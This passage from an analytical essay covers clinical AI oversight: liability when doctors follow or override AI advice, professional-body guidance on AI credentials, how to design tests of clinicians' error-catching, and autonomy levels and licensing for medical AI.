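These rules don't cover some of the tools that clinicians use. Toro-Tobon (2026) observes in *Clinician in the loop* that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, whereas risk scores in emergency departments are often built in-house and unregulated, and generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator has reviewed. In the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on what its maker says it is for. The junior doctor with the breathless patient might therefore use an image reader that a regulator has checked, a sepsis score that only the hospital has checked, and a chatbot that nobody has checked for that purpose.

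### Liability for following or rejecting AI advice

Requiring clinicians to review AI output does not determine who is responsible if a patient is harmed. Gitau considers that question unresolved in both law and philosophy. The clinician may have accepted a recommendation without enough scrutiny, the developer may have sold a system that was predictably overconfident, and the hospital may have introduced it without safeguards. The AI Act's monitoring and record-keeping rules could help an investigator find out what happened, but they don't specify how to divide the blame.

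Toro-Tobon gives an example of the pressure this puts on doctors. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay if the AI was right.

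Suppose the AI flags 100 nodules that doctors consider harmless, and five are cancers. A cautious doctor who orders a biopsy for all 100 finds every cancer, but 95 patients have an unnecessary biopsy. A more selective doctor orders 30 and finds four of the cancers. She spares 69 healthy patients a biopsy, but one patient's record shows a missed cancer and a warning that she rejected. If courts are more willing to punish that one mistake than 95 unnecessary biopsies, doctors have a legal incentive to follow the AI's warning against their own judgement.

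That would be over-reliance without automation bias, because the cautious doctor follows advice she doesn't believe. Making her more aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, would not change her decision. Clearer liability rules or a hospital policy that supports well-reasoned overrides, even when they turn out to be wrong, might change it.

Jurors might be more forgiving of the selective doctor if the record also showed that she had examined the scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag. Researchers can test this by giving mock jurors the same missed cancer case and changing only the order of reading or only the AI's advice.

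A recorded first diagnosis could also count against a doctor. If she was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer, the record proves that she gave up a correct diagnosis. Doctors who fear this may record a vague first diagnosis, and the hospital would then lose the information it needs to measure how often AI advice misleads its staff. The hospital could promise not to use these entries in disciplinary cases, but it may not be able to keep them out of court.

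Doctors may eventually face liability for not consulting AI. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, use the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which others can reasonably expect a professional to use a new capability. They suggest that a tool reaches this point only when it is validated, established, accessible and part of clinical practice. That point would differ between countries, and perhaps between a university hospital that has the software and a rural clinic that doesn't. Once AI use is expected, a doctor who avoids it to keep an independent view might have to justify that choice. Their analysis is a proposal and does not bind courts.

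### Accountability without reliable error detection

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defend the clinician's role in an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Their argument, as reported in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), is more about treatment than diagnosis. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they argue that a diagnosis does not determine what to do next, because patients have other illnesses, different circumstances and their own goals, and often differ from the people in clinical trials. They also argue that departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine and that someone has to be accountable for that decision.

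They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". A doctor who expects to see the patient again will also consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things go badly. They have in mind patients like the 75-year-old in Pozzi and colleagues' paper, who was afraid of bleeding.

Parsons and Rodman argue that a clinician owns a decision only by still reasoning about it and having a stake in the outcome, and they do not defend a signature as a safeguard. A doctor who approves 40 AI-written plans at the end of a shift would be unlikely to meet their standard for ownership.

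Their argument gives less reason to expect that clinicians will catch the AI's errors. They write that people who know they will answer for a result weigh the options differently. That may be true of a choice between treatments, but when Mosier and colleagues made pilots more accountable for their performance, the change had no significant effect on errors with automation. A doctor can also think hard about what a patient wants and still choose the wrong treatment because the AI's diagnosis was wrong.

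Toro-Tobon's objection concerns that second problem. He argues that by recommending that clinicians review AI output, the FDA, the EU and WHO shift responsibility for the software's safety from its developers to doctors. Clinicians are then expected to care for the patient while also detecting errors in a complex system whose workings are hidden. The experiments with wrong advice support his view that clinicians often miss these errors. But the screening trials show that human review can still work well when the AI is accurate and the task is narrow, so the evidence is a reason not to treat review as a failsafe rather than a reason to abandon it.

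Much of what Parsons and Rodman want is compatible with this objection. A doctor could be responsible for choosing a treatment with the patient while the developer remained responsible for the software's accuracy. Pilots are responsible for how they fly, but not for a design fault in the altimeter that they had no way to detect. It is harder to decide which of the AI's mistakes a competent doctor should have noticed. Any doctor should notice when an AI recommends penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy to it, but a competent doctor could miss a slightly low estimate of cancer risk.

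### Testing AI for places without an expert

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an article in which W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators should depend less on the individual clinician. He cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor who sees one X-ray at a time could easily miss such a pattern. Price adds that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, so clinicians often can't tell whether a system suits their patients.

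Hospitals can test software on their own patients, but small or poor hospitals often lack the money and expertise to do so, and the work falls to clinicians. In the short term, Price recommends giving clinicians clear and limited oversight duties, with training and support. In the long term, he wants developers to show that their systems work safely with minimal clinician oversight, including in places with little medical expertise. Experts would check random samples of cases after launch. He argues that this would widen access to care, because tools that need expert oversight are of little use in places without experts.

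Price's test is demanding because, if users accept nearly everything the AI suggests, the AI alone has to be accurate enough for patients. Even that may not be enough, because inexperienced users also supply the AI's information, such as the images in Edström's ultrasound experiment. Developers would have to test their systems with the least experienced likely users, and have them take the history or perform the scan rather than work from tidy case descriptions.

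The study in Kano, Nigeria, came close to such a test. The LLM's comments barely reduced the errors in community health workers' plans, so by Price's standard the LLM would not have been ready for use without a physician. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a smaller reduction in oversight, and its results support removing one of two radiologists from a narrow task, but not both.

Random checks after launch would also need large samples. If a system makes a serious error in 1% of cases and the rate doubles, experts would need to review roughly 1,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A rural clinic could not review that many, and it may have nobody qualified to judge them. A regulator or a network of clinics could pool cases if the clinics used the same version of the software and kept records of its advice.

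## Credentials for clinicians who use AI, and for the systems

Price wants developers to show that their software is safe for inexperienced users. Professional bodies have instead mostly set out what clinicians who use AI should know. Most of what they have written is advice, and it covers training far more than performance.

### What professional bodies ask of clinicians

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license American doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) notes that boards regulate doctors, not tools, and recommends holding the doctor accountable for any harm from using AI. It also recommends that doctors regularly take accredited courses on AI's benefits and risks.

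FSMB also expects doctors to have reasons for following or rejecting AI advice. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well, which is close to Jongsma and Sand's view that agreement needs justifying too. But FSMB asks doctors who depart from the advice to document their reasons, while those who follow it need only be ready to explain theirs. Sterz and colleagues warned that this kind of extra burden could discourage people from overruling the AI.

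The Joint Commission's rules on credentials and privileges apply to every hospital it accredits, but its advice on AI is voluntary. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which it wrote with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends training for each role and, where needed, for each tool. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification recognises hospitals and health systems that have governance, safeguards and monitoring in place. A certified hospital could still employ doctors who are poor at spotting wrong advice from AI.

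The American College of Radiology (ACR) sets a stricter standard in its practice parameter for imaging AI, which its council approved at its 2026 annual meeting (ACR, 2026). The version submitted to the council recommends that only licensed physicians who could do the same work without AI, and who can judge whether its output is valid, should use it. Under this recommendation, a family doctor who cannot read a chest CT unaided should not rely on AI to read one. This fits the evidence that knowledge of the disease protects against wrong advice. ACR also recommends that practices log users' training and retrain them after each new version of the AI. Because a training log records only that a radiologist was trained, practices still have to work out how to establish that the radiologist can judge the output. The document is explicitly not a legal standard of care.

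In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) applies its professional standards for all doctors to AI in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. Doctors must report safety incidents involving software, are expected to work within the limits of their competence, and are responsible for decisions they make with AI. The GMC considers it only "likely" that they will be expected to train in using it. In *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, the Medical Council of New Zealand also holds doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions. It asks them to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient, which a junior doctor may have no way of knowing.

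People interviewed in research for Health Education England, the NHS's former training body, warned that junior clinicians may accept AI predictions uncritically when they have little experience of a condition. The researchers concluded that these clinicians may need education in appraising AI output, but their finding did not create a requirement.

None of these bodies requires clinicians to pass a test of how well they diagnose with AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, reports that no nationally or internationally validated AI-specific certification exists. Clinicians' binding duties come mostly from older rules about competence and responsibility. Those rules don't specify whether a doctor who is competent only with AI's help counts as competent.

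### What a performance test would need

*AI and the double competence gap in dental education* proposes assessing students' independent competence separately from their competence with AI. The education review similarly recommends that radiology residents read cases with and without AI under supervision and record when they accept, change or override the AI's suggestions. *Preparing the AI-Ready Dentist* describes a practical examination in which students appraise the possible diagnoses an AI system gives for images of the mouth.

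The pass mark matters as much as the format. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that a practitioner should find at least two clinically significant errors in an AI-written note. If the note contained five, even a clinician who catches only 60% of errors would pass 91% of the time, and one who catches 80% would pass 99% of the time. A candidate could also pass by objecting to every sentence, unless the examiners deducted marks for false alarms.

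A better test would include three kinds of cases. Cases without AI would show what the clinician can do alone, cases with wrong advice would show how often the clinician catches the AI's errors, and cases with right advice would show whether the clinician accepts good corrections. The wrong advice should come with cases that similar clinicians nearly always get right unaided, since missing an error on a harder case may show only that the case was hard. The right advice is most informative on cases that those clinicians often get wrong unaided. Candidates might notice this pattern, so the test would also need some unscored cases, both easy ones with right advice and hard ones with wrong advice.

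A test for clinicians who use AI needs separate pass marks for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 160 of 200 cases and wrong in 40. A clinician who accepts every AI answer gets 80% of the cases right. A second clinician corrects 32 of the 40 errors and reaches the right diagnosis in 140 of the other 160 cases, for a total of 86%. Both would pass if the test had only an overall pass mark of 75%, although the first clinician caught none of the AI's errors.

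A test also needs to include many errors to tell a good clinician from a weaker one. The table assumes that all the errors are equally hard to catch and that the hospital wants to pass clinicians who catch 80% of them and fail those who catch 60%.

| Cases with wrong advice | Errors a clinician must catch to pass | Chance that a 60% clinician passes | Chance that an 80% clinician fails |
|---|---|---|---|
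| 5 | 4 | 34% | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 38% | 12% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 40 | 29 | 7% | 9% |

On a test with ten errors, more than a third of the weaker clinicians would pass. With 40 errors, the chance of each kind of wrong result would be below 10%. Showing that one particular clinician is better than another would take about 80 errors for each of them, because neither one's true rate is known in advance.

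An exam with 40 AI errors needs 200 cases if the AI is wrong in one case out of five. A radiologist who takes a minute per image could finish in under three and a half hours. Written cases would take 40 hours at about 12 minutes each, the pace of Qazi's trials, not counting any cases done without AI. Examiners could roughly halve the average number of cases by stopping once a candidate's result was clear. For image readers, a hospital could instead spread the 40 errors over a year of ordinary work, at less than one a week. This would also show how watchful they are outside an exam.

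Another weakness of a written test is that it supplies the findings that could expose the AI's mistake. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had to question a simulated patient aloud, and the patient answered only what they asked. The researchers recorded the physicians' accuracy and how often they submitted a diagnosis that matched a wrong AI suggestion. An examination in this form could detect a doctor who fails to ask the question that would rule out the AI's answer.

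A pass would apply only to a particular kind of work, as a hospital privilege does. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, considers certifying clinicians for individual AI tools, mainly through training on each tool's known failures. This training is more specific than the general courses in the trials and may work better. The white paper also suggests that if certification became a requirement, an uncertified surgeon who did not tell the patient could breach the duty of informed consent, even if the operation met the usual standard. Certification would then have legal weight, so researchers should show that certified surgeons catch more errors before it is required.

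### Licences and scopes of practice for AI

Medical boards license people, but software may soon do some of the tasks they regulate. A 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards advises boards to examine how the law defines the practice of medicine, so that they can keep overseeing those who provide care, "human or otherwise". *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) reports that the federation set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision.

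A Utah state office is going ahead with a pilot of AI-enabled prescription renewals, although the state's medical licensing board has called for its suspension, according to a letter from eleven organisations published by Public Citizen. The letter urged FSMB to press state boards to oppose such systems pending further review. Some doctors want to rule out licences for AI altogether. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the American Medical Association in March, asks the association to draft model legislation that would stop FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

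Hospitals could permit software to do specific tasks, as they do with clinicians, whereas a licence is all or nothing. Liu and Liu (November 2026) proposed five levels of autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the AI may do | Example for a patient who may have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Provide information | Displays the hospital's sepsis guideline |
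| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend a decision | Suggests sepsis and recommends antibiotics |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a person must authorise | Drafts the antibiotic order for the doctor to sign |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without approval in each case | Orders a repeat blood test when a result crosses a set value |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt to changes | Adjusts the patient's fluids overnight |

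The level applies to a particular task and action within a hospital's workflow, so the same software might be at A1 for diagnosis and A2 for ordering tests. For each use, the hospital would record an "automation scope of practice", listing what the AI may do and under what conditions. A separate safety case would set out the remaining risks and the local evidence for giving the AI that authority. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital could lower the level or suspend the action. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional, and say independent researchers still need to test whether people classify systems consistently, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care.

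The levels help decide when a person must approve an action, but they are a poor guide to how much that person contributes to the decision. If the novice from the worked example were in charge, every order from an A2 system would need the novice's signature and would nearly always get it, even when the order was wrong. Liu and Liu do require the authorisation to be informed, and they propose controls to make human review effective, so the scheme depends on hospitals being able to tell when review is effective.

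*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* has its own four-tier scope of practice and puts more weight on the task. It reserves high-stakes diagnostic judgements for physicians when the AI's output is hard to verify, a mistake could be irreversible or there is little time. A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis has little formal authority under Liu and Liu's scheme, but this paper would have a physician lead the task if nobody at the bedside could check the suggestion.

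### How far AI resembles a trainee

A hospital could supervise AI as it supervises trainees, checking everything at first and then less as the system's record improves. But a trainee's good record helps predict their work next month because they will still be much the same person, whereas an update can change software overnight. If a hospital used the software for 300 cases a month and updates came quarterly, it would have only 900 cases by the next update, fewer than the roughly 1,000 needed to detect a doubling of a 1% error rate. It would then have to start again.

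Software is also easier to retest than a clinician, because it can take a 1,000-case examination after every update. This would catch many faults before they affected patients, but it would not show how clinicians respond to the new version. The examination would also lose value if its cases entered the developer's training data.

Software's mistakes also spread further. Suppose a resident cannot recognise a rare disease and sees two patients with it each year. If 100 such residents relied on software with the same gap, it would miss about 200 patients a year. But the developer could correct the fault everywhere at once if told about it. For this reason, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals voluntarily and confidentially report AI safety events to an independent organisation that can share the lessons.

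ACR's Assess-AI registry is the closest thing radiology has to a shared track record of AI performance. It covers 171 facilities, according to *SIIM*, an AuntMinnie conference report. The registry compares the AI's output with findings that an LLM extracts from radiologists' reports, so it measures how often the AI and radiologists agree. If a radiologist follows a wrong suggestion, the registry counts the case as a match. An AI system's apparent performance could therefore improve because radiologists had stopped questioning it. To avoid this, the registry would need later diagnoses or independent readings for at least a sample of cases.

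The prospect of losing a licence may encourage a doctor to take care, but it has no such effect on software, so a licence for AI would work only as permission that someone can withdraw. Under the ACR text, practices should decide who may take a system offline and consider rules for when to do so. Taking software offline prevents further harm at that hospital, but it does not settle who should compensate a patient already harmed. FSMB's policy makes the doctor accountable, even though the developer controls the updates.

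Supervision also assumes that the supervisor knows more than the trainee. But the person checking the AI may be a first-year resident who consulted it because its answer seemed likely to be better informed than their own. Some of Health Education England's interviewees suggested treating AI output more like a report from an outside specialist, who has different expertise and only part of the clinical information. That comparison fits the resident's position better, because the resident may have information about the patient that the AI lacks. It also strengthens the case for testing the software before a resident relies on it, because a hospital has normally checked a specialist's credentials.

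### Burden and access

New credentials could keep AI away from the patients who would gain most from it. The FSMB warns boards against over-regulation and says that doctors who underestimate AI may fail to use tools that would help their patients. A rural clinic probably could not build a 200-case test, though a teaching hospital could. The ACR's requirement that users be able to work without AI would exclude most people in places with no radiologist. What appears to be an earlier ACR draft refers to licensed practitioners, but the version submitted to the council refers to licensed physicians. If other fields adopted the narrower wording, it would exclude workers like Kenya's clinical officers.

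If a credential rule barred the novice in the worked example from using the accurate AI, and the clinic had no specialist, patients would get about 19 more wrong diagnoses per 100 cases. With the less accurate AI, the same rule would add almost no wrong diagnoses. Testing the novice without AI would not show which outcome to expect.

Where there is no specialist, a fairer test would compare the local clinician using the software with the same clinician working alone. The study in Kano found almost no difference in this comparison, so patients there would have lost little if their health workers had been denied the LLM. If the software clearly helped, a clinic could allow its use for specified tasks while a senior clinician elsewhere reviewed a sample of cases, much as American hospitals evaluate new staff who have no track record there. Professional bodies could reduce the cost of testing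 by maintaining a shared bank of test cases. William Walders of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that organisations at any stage of AI governance could adopt the commission's certification, but a clinic without specialists would still need someone to review its cases.
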